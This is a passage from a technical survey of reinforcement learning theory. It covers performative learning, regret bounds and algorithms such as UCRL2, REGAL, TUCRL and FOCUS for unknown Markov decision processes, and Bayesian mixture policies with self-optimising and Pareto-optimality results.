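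The people in the sample may also respond differently from the wider population. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) analyses a worst case in which an app's existing users fulfil its predictions while the wider population does the opposite. It finds a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it.

### Responses that build up over time

People may need time to learn about a new lending rule and adjust to it, so Brown and colleagues let the new distribution depend on the previous one as well as on the deployed model. In one version, the population moves a fixed fraction of the way towards its eventual response each round.

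If this fraction is one fifth in the first coin example, the stable point stays the same, but each round of retraining reduces the distance to it by 15% instead of 75%. Shrinking the distance to less than 1% of its initial value then takes 29 rounds instead of four.

Short trials also mislead, as they do against tit-for-tat. If the learner switches from the stable model to the optimal one, the population has hardly responded after one round, and the loss rises from 0.2322 to 0.2353. The optimal model doesn't do better until the fifth round, so a learner that tries each model for only a round or two would reject it.

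Retraining may also fail where it would have converged without the delay. If the new distribution can shift by up to $\varepsilon$ per unit of change in either the model or the previous distribution, Brown and colleagues require

$$\varepsilon\left(1 + \frac{\beta}{\gamma}\right) < 1 .$$

To see why, suppose the learner keeps one model in place. Each round's shift partly carries over to the next, so the eventual response can reach $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$ per unit change in the model. The new condition is equivalent to keeping this long-run sensitivity below $\gamma/\beta$. When $\beta = \gamma$, the limit on $\varepsilon$ falls from 1 to $\frac12$. In Brown and colleagues' counterexample, the next outcome is $1 + \varepsilon y + \varepsilon\theta$, where $y$ is the current outcome. At $\varepsilon = 0.6$, each change of model is 20% larger than the one before.

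The learner can also wait for the population to settle before each retraining. This usually takes more rounds in total but can require fewer retrainings. Brown and colleagues compared the two approaches in their credit simulation, where one group of applicants responded at once, another responded one round late, and a third responded two rounds late. Over the first ten rounds, under both approaches, the model classified about 2% more of the fastest group than of the slowest as unlikely to default.

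Brown and colleagues acknowledge that an institution has no clear way to check whether a fixed response rule exists, or how sensitive it is. They therefore conclude only that retraining is sensible if the world does not respond too strongly to the model or to its own past.

### Performative reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the learner chooses a policy for acting in a series of states, and its actions affect which state comes next. In *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022) study the case where the policy also changes the rewards and the probabilities of moving between states. For example, other drivers may change their habits once self-driving cars become common. A policy is stable if it is the best one for the environment it creates.

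Mandal and colleagues show that a learner can reach a stable policy by repeatedly finding the best policy for the current environment, provided the environment does not respond too strongly. They add a regularisation term that makes the objective strongly concave (the counterpart of strong convexity when the learner maximises reward), so small changes in the environment do not cause large changes in the best policy. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (2024) extends this result to problems with many states that share a linear structure, and bounds the distance between the stable and optimal policies.

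*Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies stability for learners that deploy one policy after another. In this model, if the learner draws its policies from a mixture, the environment responds to the policy in use, not to the mixture. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) looks for the policy with the highest reward in the environment that policy creates. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case in which the rewards and transition probabilities do not depend on the policy.

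## An unknown Markov decision process

In a *Markov decision process*, the learner observes a state that its actions change, and that state determines the rewards available next. The environment follows the same rule in every round, whatever policy the learner adopts. The learner does not know this rule and can learn about it only from the states it reaches.

A finite process has $S$ states and $A$ actions. If the learner takes action $a$ in state $s$, it receives a reward with mean $r(s,a)$ between 0 and 1, and the next state is $s'$ with probability $p(s' \mid s,a)$, regardless of earlier history. For example, a repeated game against tit-for-tat is a process with two states, one for each move tit-for-tat can make in the current round. The learner's move in this round determines the state in the next.

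Since the state contains everything relevant, the learner can reach the highest long-run average reward with a policy that always takes the same action in the same state. If it can get from any state to any other, this average, $\rho^*$, does not depend on where it starts. Its regret after $T$ rounds is

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T) = T\rho^* - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t .$$

The following example resembles one that Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2018) use in *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes*. A learner starts in the first of two states:

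- **Low state.** The learner earns 0.5 if it stays. If it tries to leave, it earns nothing in that round and moves to the high state with probability $p$.
- **High state.** The learner earns 1 in every round. It can stay or go back to the low state.

The best policy keeps trying until it succeeds and then stays, so $\rho^* = 1$. A learner that never tries has regret $T/2$. Its external regret is zero because, with the recorded states held fixed, staying earned 0.5 in every round and trying would have earned nothing. The benchmark $\rho^*$ is what the best policy earns in the states it reaches itself, so it includes the effects of the environment's reactions, as policy regret does. $\rho^*$ leaves out the time the best policy needs to reach the high state, but this time does not grow with $T$.

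### Planning on the best estimate

A model-based learner counts how often each action in each state led to each next state, and uses these frequencies as estimates of the transition probabilities. It estimates the mean rewards in the same way. Then it plans with the estimates, acts on the plan, updates the estimates from what it observes, and plans again.

The simplest version always follows the best policy for its current estimates. Suppose $p = 0.01$ and the learner's first ten attempts to leave the low state fail, which happens about 90% of the time. Its estimate of $p$ is then 0, so it stops trying to leave. It therefore gets no further data about leaving, and the estimate stays at 0.

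Even a large sample may miss transitions that matter for planning. *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (2026) describes a state from which each of $A$ actions has the same small chance of reaching the rest of the process. If the learner has $n$ samples of each action and this chance is $1/(2An)$, the data contain no exit more than half the time. With two actions and 1,000 samples of each, the chance of leaving the state on each try is 1 in 4,000. A planner that uses data with no exits as its model of the process will calculate that the learner can never get more reward than the state itself provides, however good the rest of the process is.

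### Optimism

Optimistic planning, which Nguyen-Tang and Arora use for Markov games, avoids this problem. The learner acts as if the most favorable model that fits the data were true. In the example, suppose the learner knows everything except $p$ and considers a value of $p$ plausible if it gives the observed run of failures a probability of at least 5%. The largest plausible value is about 0.26 after ten failures and about 0.03 after 100, but it never reaches zero. The learner keeps trying because any positive $p$ makes a long-run average of 1 attainable, since a finite delay does not lower that average.

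It succeeds after $1/p$ attempts on average and earns 1 less than $\rho^*$ on each, so its expected regret is at most $1/p$, or 100 if $p = 0.01$. The learner that gave up after ten failures has a regret of about 500,000 after a million rounds.

A learner that acts on an optimistic model either gets the reward it expected or, if the model is wrong, collects evidence against it. A pessimistic error is not corrected this way, because the learner avoids the actions that would reveal it.

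Optimism is not always worthwhile in a short game. In the example, a learner that keeps trying earns more on average than one that stays, but only if the game lasts longer than about $1.6/p$ rounds, or 160 rounds if $p = 0.01$.

### UCRL2

Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, turned optimism into an algorithm for any finite process in which the learner can get from every state to every other. Their algorithm, UCRL2, needs to know only the number of states and actions and a permitted probability of failure, $\delta$. It works in episodes:

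1. At the start of the episode, in round $t$, count the number of times $N(s,a)$ that the learner has taken each action in each state. Calculate the average rewards $\hat r(s,a)$ and transition frequencies $\hat p(\cdot \mid s,a)$.
2. Form the *confidence set*, which contains every model whose rewards and transition probabilities are close enough to these estimates.
3. Find a policy and a model in the set that together give the highest long-run average reward, to within $1/\sqrt t$.
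4. Follow this policy until the learner has taken some action in some state as often during the episode as in all earlier episodes together (or once, if it had never taken it before). Then return to step 1.

In step 2, a model with rewards $\tilde r$ and transition probabilities $\tilde p$ belongs to the confidence set if, for every state and action,

$$|\tilde r - \hat r| \le \sqrt{\frac{7\ln(2SAt/\delta)}{2N}}, \qquad \sum_{s'}|\tilde p(s') - \hat p(s')| \le \sqrt{\frac{14\,S\ln(2At/\delta)}{N}},$$

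where $N$ is $N(s,a)$, or 1 if the learner has never taken the action there. These limits are cautious. If the learner in the example has made 5,000 failed attempts in 10,000 rounds, and $\delta = 0.05$, UCRL2 still treats a success rate of almost 14% as plausible. It also considers that staying might lead to the high state, so it spends some rounds checking this too.

Step 3 looks difficult because the confidence set contains infinitely many models. Jaksch and colleagues solve it with *extended value iteration*, which chooses the model and the policy in one calculation. Let $u_i(s)$ be the most that the learner could earn in $i$ rounds from state $s$ if it could pick any plausible model in each round. Starting from $u_0 = 0$, the algorithm calculates

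$$u_{i+1}(s) = \max_a \Bigl\{ \tilde r(s,a) + \max_{\tilde p} \sum_{s'} \tilde p(s')\,u_i(s') \Bigr\},$$

where $\tilde r(s,a)$ is the highest plausible reward. The inner maximum has a simple solution, which is to move as much probability as the limit allows to the best next state and take it from the worst ones. Suppose the estimated probabilities of the best, middle and worst next states are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the total difference may be at most 0.2. The optimistic probabilities are then 0.8, 0.2 and 0. The calculation stops when $u_{i+1} - u_i$ is nearly the same in every state, since each extra round then adds about the same reward wherever the learner starts.

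The doubling rule in step 4 keeps the number of episodes below $SA\log_2(8T/SA)$. With two states and two actions, a million rounds contain at most 83 episodes. The learner needs long episodes because a new policy may increase the reward only after the learner has reached better states, just as cooperating with tit-for-tat increases the reward only after the first round.

### The diameter

To get from one state to another, the learner can use whichever policy makes the trip shortest on average. The *diameter* $D$ is the expected length of the longest such trip:

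$$D = \max_{s \ne s'} \min_\pi \mathbb E\bigl[\text{rounds to reach } s' \text{ from } s \text{ under } \pi\bigr].$$

Tit-for-tat has a diameter of 1, because the learner's current move determines the opponent's next move. The process with the low and high states has a diameter of $1/p$. The grim-trigger opponent has an infinite diameter, because after one defection no policy leads back to cooperation. Theorists call a process with a finite diameter *communicating*.

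A finite diameter limits the damage from any single mistake. (Value-stability is a similar condition for environments without visible states.) When UCRL2 first reaches the high state, it has no data showing that the other action leads back down. After testing that action once, it needs an average of $1/p$ rounds to return. A learner that tests many unfamiliar actions may lose this time repeatedly.

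Jaksch and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$, the regret of UCRL2 is at most

$$34\,D\,S\sqrt{A\,T\ln(T/\delta)}$$

for any starting state and any $T > 1$. They also prove a lower bound for every algorithm. If $S$ and $A$ are at least 10, $D \ge 20\log_A S$ and $T \ge DSA$, some process with these parameters forces an expected regret of at least $0.015\sqrt{DSAT}$.

The two bounds grow at the same rate in $T$, apart from a logarithm, but differ greatly in size. With ten states, ten actions, a diameter of 20 and $\delta = 0.05$, the upper bound guarantees an average regret of 0.1 per round only after about 1.4 trillion rounds. The lower bound for a million rounds is 671, or less than 0.001 per round. In the two-state example, the expected loss from finding the high state is only 100 for a diameter of 100, so the general upper bound gives little information about easy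 processes.

Jaksch and colleagues prove a second upper bound that grows only logarithmically with $T$. Its main term is $34^2 D^2S^2A\ln T/g$, where $g$ is the gap in average reward between the best and the second-best policy. This bound is better than the first for long games, provided the gap is not too small.

### Where the bounds come from

With high probability, the confidence set contains the true process in every episode, so the highest average reward in the set is at least $\rho^*$. Apart from chance and the small planning error, the regret in an episode is then at most the difference between what the policy would earn in the optimistic model and what it actually earns. This difference can be large only if the model is wrong about actions that the learner takes, and the possible error shrinks each time the learner takes them.

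The diameter limits how much reward the learner can lose because of an error. In the optimistic calculation, the values of starting in two different states differ by at most $D$, because the learner could travel from the worse state to the better one in at most $D$ rounds on average and lose at most $D$ in reward on the way. An error in the probabilities of the next state therefore reduces the learner's reward by at most about $D$ times the size of the error.

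After $N$ trials of an action in a state, the error is of order $\sqrt{S/N}$, so the next trial can add a loss of up to about $D\sqrt{S/N}$. The total loss is largest when the learner spreads its $T$ rounds evenly over all $SA$ combinations of state and action, which makes it of order $D\sqrt S \cdot \sqrt{SAT} = DS\sqrt{AT}$. Each change of policy can add a further loss of up to $D$, but the doubling rule keeps these changes rare.

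Jaksch and colleagues prove the lower bound by hiding one slightly better action among many. They start with two states, one with reward 0 and the other with reward 1. Every action moves the learner to the other state with probability $4/D$, except for one action in the zero-reward state, which does so with probability $4/D + \varepsilon$. The full environment has about $S/2$ copies of this pair of states, and only one copy contains the better action.

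The learner must test roughly $SA/4$ candidates, and needs about $4/(D\varepsilon^2)$ trials of each to detect such a small difference. Until it finds the right one, its loss per round is proportional to $D\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is of order $\sqrt{SA/(DT)}$, the search takes most of the $T$ rounds, and the total loss is of order $\sqrt{DSAT}$.

These results assume that the process never changes. If it changes up to $\ell - 1$ times and the learner knows $\ell$, restarting UCRL2 at growing intervals keeps regret to order $\ell^{1/3}T^{2/3}DS\sqrt A$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Regret is then measured against the best policy for each period between changes. Rewards that change in every round are harder to handle. Jaksch and colleagues cite a result by Jia Yuan Yu and others that an opponent who chooses the rewards in response to the learner's history can force regret that grows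 linearly.

### The span

The diameter exaggerates the difficulty of a process if the states that are hard to reach are hardly better than the others. Bartlett and Tewari (2012), in *REGAL*, therefore measure the value of each state. The *bias* $h^*(s)$ describes how much more or less total reward the learner can expect if it starts in state $s$ instead of another state. It satisfies

$$h^*(s) + \rho^* = \max_a \Bigl\{ r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,h^*(s') \Bigr\}.$$

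The *span* is the difference between the highest and lowest bias. In the two-state example it is $1/p$, the same as the diameter, because the learner needs $1/p$ attempts on average, counting the successful one, and loses a reward of 1 on each. If every action in the low state gave a reward of 0.99 and $p$ were 0.001, the diameter would still be 1,000, but the span would be only 10.

Bartlett and Tewari prove that the span is never larger than the diameter and can be much smaller. It can be finite even when the diameter is infinite, as happens in *weakly communicating* processes. These may contain states that the learner eventually leaves for good under every policy, but it can get from any of the remaining states to any other. Bartlett and Tewari do not go beyond this class, because in a general process the learner may enter a state from which it can no longer reach the best rewards. Such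 *multichain* processes require other safeguards, like a mentor.

Their algorithm, REGAL, resembles UCRL2 but favours plausible models with a small span by maximising the average reward minus a penalty proportional to the span. One version considers only models with a span of at most $H$. If the true span is within this limit, this version's regret is of order $HS\sqrt{AT}$, ignoring logarithmic factors.

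Bartlett and Tewari also described a version that does not need to know $H$, but Fruit and colleagues later found an error in its proof. The proof replaces the actual length of a stretch of play with its maximum possible length in both a positive and a negative term, and this is valid only in the positive one. Fruit and colleagues could not repair the proof, and suspected that penalising the span might not be enough to learn processes with an infinite diameter.

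### Posterior sampling

*Posterior sampling*, or Thompson sampling, is a Bayesian method of exploring that doesn't require finding the most favourable model. The learner starts with a prior probability distribution over possible processes and updates it from the data. At the start of each episode, it draws one process at random from the updated distribution and follows the best policy for that process. The method also has a version for much more general environments.

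Suppose the learner in the two-state example gives a probability of one half to $p = 0$ and spreads the other half evenly over all values between 0 and 1. After $n$ failed attempts, the probability that leaving is possible at all is $1/(n+2)$. After 98 failures, the learner therefore has only a 1 in 100 chance of drawing a process in which it should try to leave. It never stops trying entirely, but it tries less and less often. If its prior had excluded $p = 0$, it would try to leave after every draw.

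Two research groups, led by Yi Ouyang and Georgios Theocharous, proved that the regret of posterior sampling, averaged over the prior, is at most of order $HS\sqrt{AT}$, where $H$ is the largest span of any process the learner might draw. Fruit and colleagues point out that $H$ is probably infinite for most continuous priors in common use.

Their example has two states, one with reward 0 and the other with reward 1, and a single action that switches between them with probability $\theta$. The span is $1/(2\theta)$, which is 500 for $\theta = 0.001$ and grows without limit as $\theta$ approaches zero. The learner has no decisions to make, so its regret is not a problem, but the bounds still give no guarantee if the prior allows every positive $\theta$. To avoid this, the prior has to contain information about the span.

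Shipra Agrawal and Randy Jia combined posterior sampling with optimism to obtain a worst-case regret bound. *Optimistic Q-learning for average reward and episodic reinforcement learning* (2024) gives this bound as order $DS\sqrt{AT}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, the same as for UCRL2.

### States that may be unreachable

Designers of learning systems often include states that can never occur. Fruit and colleagues give the example of the video game Breakout, in which the player knocks bricks out of a wall. A wall with a single hole in the middle is easy to describe, but the player can't produce it from a full wall. In a standard taxi simulation, 100 of the 500 states are unreachable.

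UCRL2 fails in such processes. It treats a state it has never visited as giving the maximum reward, and every action as having some small chance of reaching it. If $p = 0$ in the two-state example, staying is optimal and $\rho^*$ is 0.5, but an optimistic learner keeps trying to leave. It loses 0.5 in every round, so its regret is $T/2$.

Fruit and colleagues' TUCRL algorithm limits this kind of optimism. If the learner has taken an action in a state more than about $\sqrt{t/(SA)}$ times without reaching any new state, TUCRL treats all transitions from there to unvisited states as impossible. With two states and two actions, this threshold is 50 trials at round 10,000 and 500 at round 1,000,000. Because the threshold keeps rising, the learner eventually tries again.

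If the learner starts in a part of the process where it can always return to its starting state, the regret of TUCRL grows as $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors. The bound depends only on the diameter of that part. In the taxi simulation, the regret of a UCRL algorithm grew linearly while TUCRL learned. After the researchers removed the unreachable states, the two algorithms performed similarly.

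A learner with no prior knowledge can't have both fast discovery and logarithmic regret. Suppose it makes only about $\ln T$ attempts to leave when $p = 0$, which is 14 attempts in a million rounds. If $p$ is actually $1/14$, there is about a 35% chance that all 14 attempts fail, and the learner then loses at least half a million units of reward. To allow 1,000 attempts, the game would have to last $e^{1000}$ rounds. Fruit and colleagues use this argument to prove that any algorithm with logarithmic regret at $p = 0$ can need time exponential in $1/p$, or in some power of $1/p$, to learn when $p$ is small but positive. They prefer to accept regret of order $\sqrt T$ at $p = 0$ so that the algorithm learns within a reasonable time when $p$ is positive.

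### The best bounds known

For weakly communicating processes with a given span, no algorithm can guarantee regret below order $\sqrt{\mathrm{span}\cdot SAT}$. Zihan Zhang and Xiangyang Ji matched this rate in 2019, but their algorithm must be given the span and takes too much computation to be practical. *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* (Boone and Zhang, 2024) removed both limitations. Its algorithm, PMEVI-DT, estimates from the data how much the states differ in value and rules out optimistic calculations that imply implausible differences.

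The guarantee of PMEVI-DT reaches the optimal rate only after an enormous number of rounds. Zamir, Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs*, greatly reduce this number with an algorithm called FOCUS. The last column below applies their formulas to a process with ten states, ten actions and a span of 10, ignoring constants and logarithms:

| Algorithm | Growth of regret | Needs to know the span | Practical to compute | Rounds until the optimal rate applies |
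|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCRL2 | $DS\sqrt{AT}$ | no | yes | no such guarantee |
| Zhang and Ji | $\sqrt{\mathrm{span}\cdot SAT}$ | yes | no | $10^{18}$ |
| PMEVI-DT | $\sqrt{\mathrm{span}\cdot SAT}$ | no | yes | $10^{70}$ |
| FOCUS, span known | $\sqrt{\mathrm{span}\cdot SAT}$ | yes | yes | $10^5$ |
| FOCUS, span unknown | $\sqrt{\mathrm{span}\cdot SAT}$ | no | yes | $10^6$ |

Like UCRL2, FOCUS estimates the transition probabilities and makes a new plan whenever a visit count doubles. But it adds a bonus to the estimated value of each action instead of searching through a set of models. The bonus is larger if the learner has rarely taken the action or if the possible next states differ widely in value. FOCUS also limits how far any state's estimated value can exceed the lowest one. If the learner knows the span, the limit is twice the span. Otherwise it is $\sqrt{T/(S^3A)}$. With ten states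 and ten actions, this is 10 in a game of a million rounds and 100 in a game of 100 million.

FOCUS plans with discounted rewards, so a reward one round later counts for $\gamma$ times as much. Zamir and colleagues first bound its *$\gamma$-regret*, which compares the learner with the best discounted reward available from its current state. A learner can have low $\gamma$-regret and still perform poorly. In the two-state example with $p = 0.01$, staying in the low state is optimal for any $\gamma$ below about 0.99, so a learner that never leaves has no $\gamma$-regret. Zamir and colleagues avoid this problem by setting $\gamma = 1 - 1/T$. In a weakly communicating process, ordinary regret then exceeds $\gamma$-regret by at most twice the span.

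In a deterministic process, the regret of FOCUS hardly grows with $T$ if the learner knows the span, because one trial of each action is enough to know where it leads. Zamir and colleagues prove that if the learner doesn't know the span, its regret bound must include a term of order $\mathrm{span}^2\cdot SA$ in addition to the term that grows as $\sqrt T$. With a known span, this extra term need only grow in proportion to the span. Their proof uses two processes, one with a much larger span than the other, and shows that no single algorithm can achieve a smaller extra term in both.

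## An unknown environment from a countable class

A rival airline may set its fares based on everything a company has done over the past five years. A small set of states can't describe such a rival, and the learner may never face the same situation twice, so it can't count how often each action in each state led to each next state.

The learner can still learn if it has a list of candidate environments that includes the true one. Each candidate's responses may depend on the whole history in any way. The list may be infinite, as long as it is *countable*, meaning we can number its members 1, 2, 3 and so on. For example, the environments that computer programs can simulate form a countable list, because we can sort the programs by length and then alphabetically.

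### The Bayesian mixture

For a candidate $\nu$ and a history $h$, let $\nu(h)$ be the probability that $\nu$ produces the observations and rewards in $h$ if the learner takes the actions in $h$. The learner gives each candidate a prior weight $w_\nu > 0$, with all weights adding up to 1. The *Bayesian mixture* is the weighted average

$$\xi(h) = \sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(h).$$

After the history $h$, Bayes' rule changes the weight of $\nu$ to $w_\nu\,\nu(h)/\xi(h)$. Suppose there are two candidate partners with equal weights, one that cooperates 90% of the time and one that cooperates 50% of the time. The mixture predicts cooperation with probability 70%. If the partner cooperates, the weight of the first candidate rises from 50% to 64%, and the next prediction is 76%.

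### Predicting and acting

In a passive environment, the mixture soon predicts almost as well as the true environment $\mu$ would. If $x_t$ is the observation in round $t$ and $x_{<t}$ are the earlier ones, the total expected squared error of its predictions is bounded by

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbb E\sum_{x}\bigl(\mu(x\mid x_{<t})-\xi(x\mid x_{<t})\bigr)^2\;\le\;\ln\frac{1}{w_\mu}.$$

Ray Solomonoff found the original form of this result in 1978. Hutter proves it in *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction* as follows. The mixture $\xi$ includes the term $w_\mu\,\mu$, so the ratio of $\mu$'s probability for the whole sequence to $\xi$'s is at most $1/w_\mu$. The logarithm of this ratio is a sum with one term per round, and the expected value of each term is the relative entropy between the two predictions. This relative entropy is at least as large as their squared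 error, so the expected squared errors add up to at most $\ln(1/w_\mu)$.

With 1,000 equally weighted candidates, the bound is 6.9. If the learner is forecasting rain, its forecast differs from the true probability by more than 10 percentage points in at most 345 rounds on average, however long it continues. *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag, 2018) adds a guarantee for single runs. With 1,000 candidates, the total relative entropy stays below 138 with probability at least 95%.

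Good predictions lead to good decisions as long as the decisions don't affect what comes next. Over any number of rounds, a learner that minimises its expected loss under the mixture loses at most $2D + 2\sqrt{LD}$ more than one that knows $\mu$, where $D = \ln(1/w_\mu)$ and $L$ is the loss of the learner that knows $\mu$. If $L$ is 1,000, the learner with 1,000 candidates loses at most about 180 more.

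The bound on prediction errors also holds if the learner's actions affect the environment, but it then covers only predictions of what follows the actions the learner takes. Suppose the learner's opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma is either tit-for-tat or a player who always cooperates. If the learner always cooperates, both candidates predict cooperation in every round, so the mixture makes no errors and the weights never change. But if the opponent is the player who always cooperates, the learner earns 3 per round and never discovers that it could earn 5 by defecting.

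*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* states that loss bounds like those for prediction cannot hold for learners whose actions affect the environment. Acting can be much harder than predicting, even in a simple case. If exactly one of 1,000 buttons gives a reward and the learner doesn't know which, it presses about 500 wrong buttons on average before finding it. A learner that has to predict a sequence of heads and tails, and knows the sequence is one of 1,000 candidates, makes at most 14 mistakes on average. It makes fewer mistakes because one coin toss can rule out half of the remaining sequences, while pressing a wrong button rules out only that button.

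### The Bayes-optimal policy

A policy is *self-optimising* for a class of environments if its long-run average reward reaches the optimum in each of them. *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (Hutter, 2002) shows that if any policy is self-optimising for the class, then planning with the mixture is too.

Let $V_\nu^\pi$ be the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ over $m$ rounds in environment $\nu$, and let $V_\nu^*$ be the most that any policy can expect there. The *Bayes-optimal policy* $\pi_\xi$ maximises the expected reward under the mixture. Since the mixture's probabilities are weighted averages, so are its expected rewards:

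$$V_\xi^\pi = \sum_\nu w_\nu V_\nu^\pi .$$

Now take any other policy $\tilde\pi$ as a comparison. Then

$$w_\mu\bigl(V_\mu^* - V_\mu^{\pi_\xi}\bigr) \;\le\; \sum_\nu w_\nu\bigl(V_\nu^* - V_\nu^{\pi_\xi}\bigr) \;\le\; \sum_\nu w_\nu\bigl(V_\nu^* - V_\nu^{\tilde\pi}\bigr).$$

The first inequality holds because no term in the sum is negative, and the second because $\pi_\xi$ has the highest weighted average reward of all policies. If the shortfall of $\tilde\pi$ per round goes to zero in every environment, then the weighted average on the right, divided by $m$, also goes to zero. This is true even in an infinite class, where the shortfall may shrink more slowly in some environments than in others, because we can choose finitely many environments so that the rest have as little total weight as we like, and no environment can contribute more than its weight. The shortfall of the Bayes-optimal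 policy per round in the true environment therefore also goes to zero.

The proof does not require the learner to find $\tilde\pi$ or know what it looks like. But the bound on the learner's own shortfall is the average shortfall of $\tilde\pi$ divided by $w_\mu$. With 1,000 equally weighted candidates, the learner's shortfall may be up to 1,000 times that average.

The theorem applies to any countable class of Markov decision processes in which the learner can reach every state from every other. Hutter's comparison policy acts at random for about $m^{2/3}$ rounds, estimates the transition probabilities, and then follows the best policy for these estimates. The random phase takes up about $m^{-1/3}$ of the $m$ rounds, and the estimates have errors of about the same size, so the shortfall per round shrinks as $m^{-1/3}$. At this rate, reducing the shortfall by a factor of 1,000 takes a billion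 times as many rounds.

Some classes have no self-optimising policy. Suppose the opponent is either an unconditional cooperator or the grim trigger. A learner that never defects earns 3 per round against the cooperator, when it could earn 5, but a learner that defects even once can then earn only 1 per round against the grim trigger, when it could have earned 3. In a long game, the Bayes-optimal policy defects early if the grim trigger's prior weight is below one half, and otherwise cooperates until close to the end. Replacing the grim trigger with tit-for-tat removes the difficulty, because a single defection then reveals the opponent's type and loses little reward.

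### The planning horizon

In this version of the theorem, the learner plans for a fixed number of rounds $m$, and each $m$ may require a different policy. Hutter removes this limitation by multiplying the reward in each round $k$ by a discount factor $\gamma_k$, where the factors have a finite sum. If some sequence of policies approaches, in every environment, the best discounted reward still attainable, then the single Bayes-optimal policy does too. To use this result, one usually has to prove the condition for every possible sequence of past actions, since it is hard to predict which actions the Bayes-optimal policy will take.

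The discount factors affect how far ahead the learner looks. With $\gamma_k = 1/k^2$, half of the remaining weight after round $k$ falls on about the next $k$ rounds, so the learner looks further ahead as $k$ grows. With the usual geometric factors, such as $\gamma_k = 0.99^k$, half of the remaining weight always falls on the next 69 rounds, and an experiment whose benefits take longer than that to arrive may never seem worthwhile. Hutter's result for Markov decision processes therefore requires a horizon that grows without limit. The small planner in Poland and Hutter's simulations, which looked only eight rounds ahead, had a similar problem with three-tit-for-tat.

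### Pareto optimality

The Bayes-optimal policy is also *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment of the class and better in at least one. This requires no condition on the class, because a policy that did so would have a higher weighted average reward than the Bayes-optimal policy, which maximises that average.

However, Pareto optimality guarantees very little about how well a policy performs. When the opponent is either the cooperator or the grim trigger, "always defect" is Pareto-optimal because no other policy earns as much against the cooperator. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that in the class of all computable environments, every policy is Pareto-optimal, including one that ignores all observations.

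To see why, suppose policy B does better than policy A in some environment. Then the two policies must choose different actions after some history. The class also contains an environment that produces this history and then gives a reward of 1 forever if the learner takes A's action and 0 forever if it takes any other. B does worse than A in that environment, so B is not an improvement under the definition.

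Hutter also proves a stronger property, *balanced Pareto optimality*, which limits how much another policy can gain in some environments by losing in others. If the other policy loses 1 in an environment with weight 0.1 and loses nothing elsewhere, it can gain at most 100 in an environment with weight 0.001. This property is more informative, but it depends on the weights, so a policy that has it under one prior may not have it under another.

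### Recoverable and value-stable environments

Hutter's theorem does not establish which classes have a self-optimising policy. Ryabko and Hutter partly answer this question with two conditions on what the learner can still achieve after making mistakes.

An environment is *recoverable* if, after any finite history, some policy still reaches the best upper long-run average reward with probability 1. Unlike the grim trigger, tit-for-tat is recoverable, because the learner can start cooperating at any time and earn 3 per round from the next round on.

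For any countable class of recoverable environments, Ryabko and Hutter construct a policy that reaches the best upper average reward in each of them. The policy treats each environment in the class as a candidate for the true one, and returns to every candidate infinitely often. It follows the best policy for the current candidate until the average reward is close enough to the optimum for that candidate or the data make the candidate implausible. It then moves to another candidate and reduces the allowed gap between the average reward and the optimum.

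An upper average is a weak measure of success. The learner's average reward repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to the optimum, but in between it may fall far below, for stretches that may get longer and longer.

To keep the average near the optimum, the learner must also be able to recover quickly. Let $r_1^*, r_2^*, \dots$ be the expected rewards of someone who has acted optimally from the start, with a long-run average equal to the optimum. An environment is *value-stable* if, for every $\varepsilon > 0$ and after every history $h_{<k}$, there is a policy whose rewards $r_i$ satisfy

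$$P\left(\sum_{i=k}^{k+n} r_i^* - \sum_{i=k}^{k+n} r_i \;>\; d(k,\varepsilon) + n\varepsilon \;\Big|\; h_{<k}\right) \;\le\; \varphi(n,\varepsilon) \quad\text{for all } n,$$

where $d(k,\varepsilon)/k$ goes to zero as $k$ grows, and the sum of $\varphi(n,\varepsilon)$ over all $n$ is finite.

The term $d(k,\varepsilon)$ is the reward lost while recovering from $k$ bad rounds. If it grows as $\sqrt k$, a learner that acts badly for 10,000 rounds and then identifies the environment will lose about 100 units of reward before it matches the reference policy's rate of reward. The term $n\varepsilon$ allows for a small error per round. The probability $\varphi$ that bad luck makes the loss larger must have the same upper bound for every history, so that past mistakes can't make the rewards increasingly unreliable.

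Ryabko and Hutter prove that every countable class of value-stable environments has a self-optimising policy. Like the result for recoverable environments, the theorem gives no bound on the number of rounds the learner needs.

Passive prediction problems are value-stable. In Ryabko and Hutter's version, the learner gives a range for the probability of each possible next observation and earns a reward of 1 if all its ranges are right. A learner that knows the environment can give the right ranges whatever it said before. The Markov decision processes covered by Hutter's theorem are also value-stable, because from any state the learner can reach the states that the optimal policy uses, and the expected time this takes does not depend on how long it has been acting badly.

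### Testing a more promising hypothesis

Ryabko and Hutter prove their theorem by constructing the self-optimising policy. Call the best long-run average reward in a candidate environment its *value*. If all candidates are deterministic, the policy works roughly as follows:

1. Take the first candidate on the list that fits the history as the working hypothesis. Follow its best policy until the average reward is within $\varepsilon$ of its value.
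2. Find the first candidate that also fits the history but has a higher value. From this round, $k$, follow the best policy for this rival hypothesis.
3. End the test when the reward falls behind what the rival hypothesis predicts by more than $d(k)$ plus a small error per round, or at round $3k$ if that comes first.
4. If the history now contradicts either hypothesis, replace it with the next suitable candidate. Otherwise keep both, reduce $\varepsilon$, and return to step 1.

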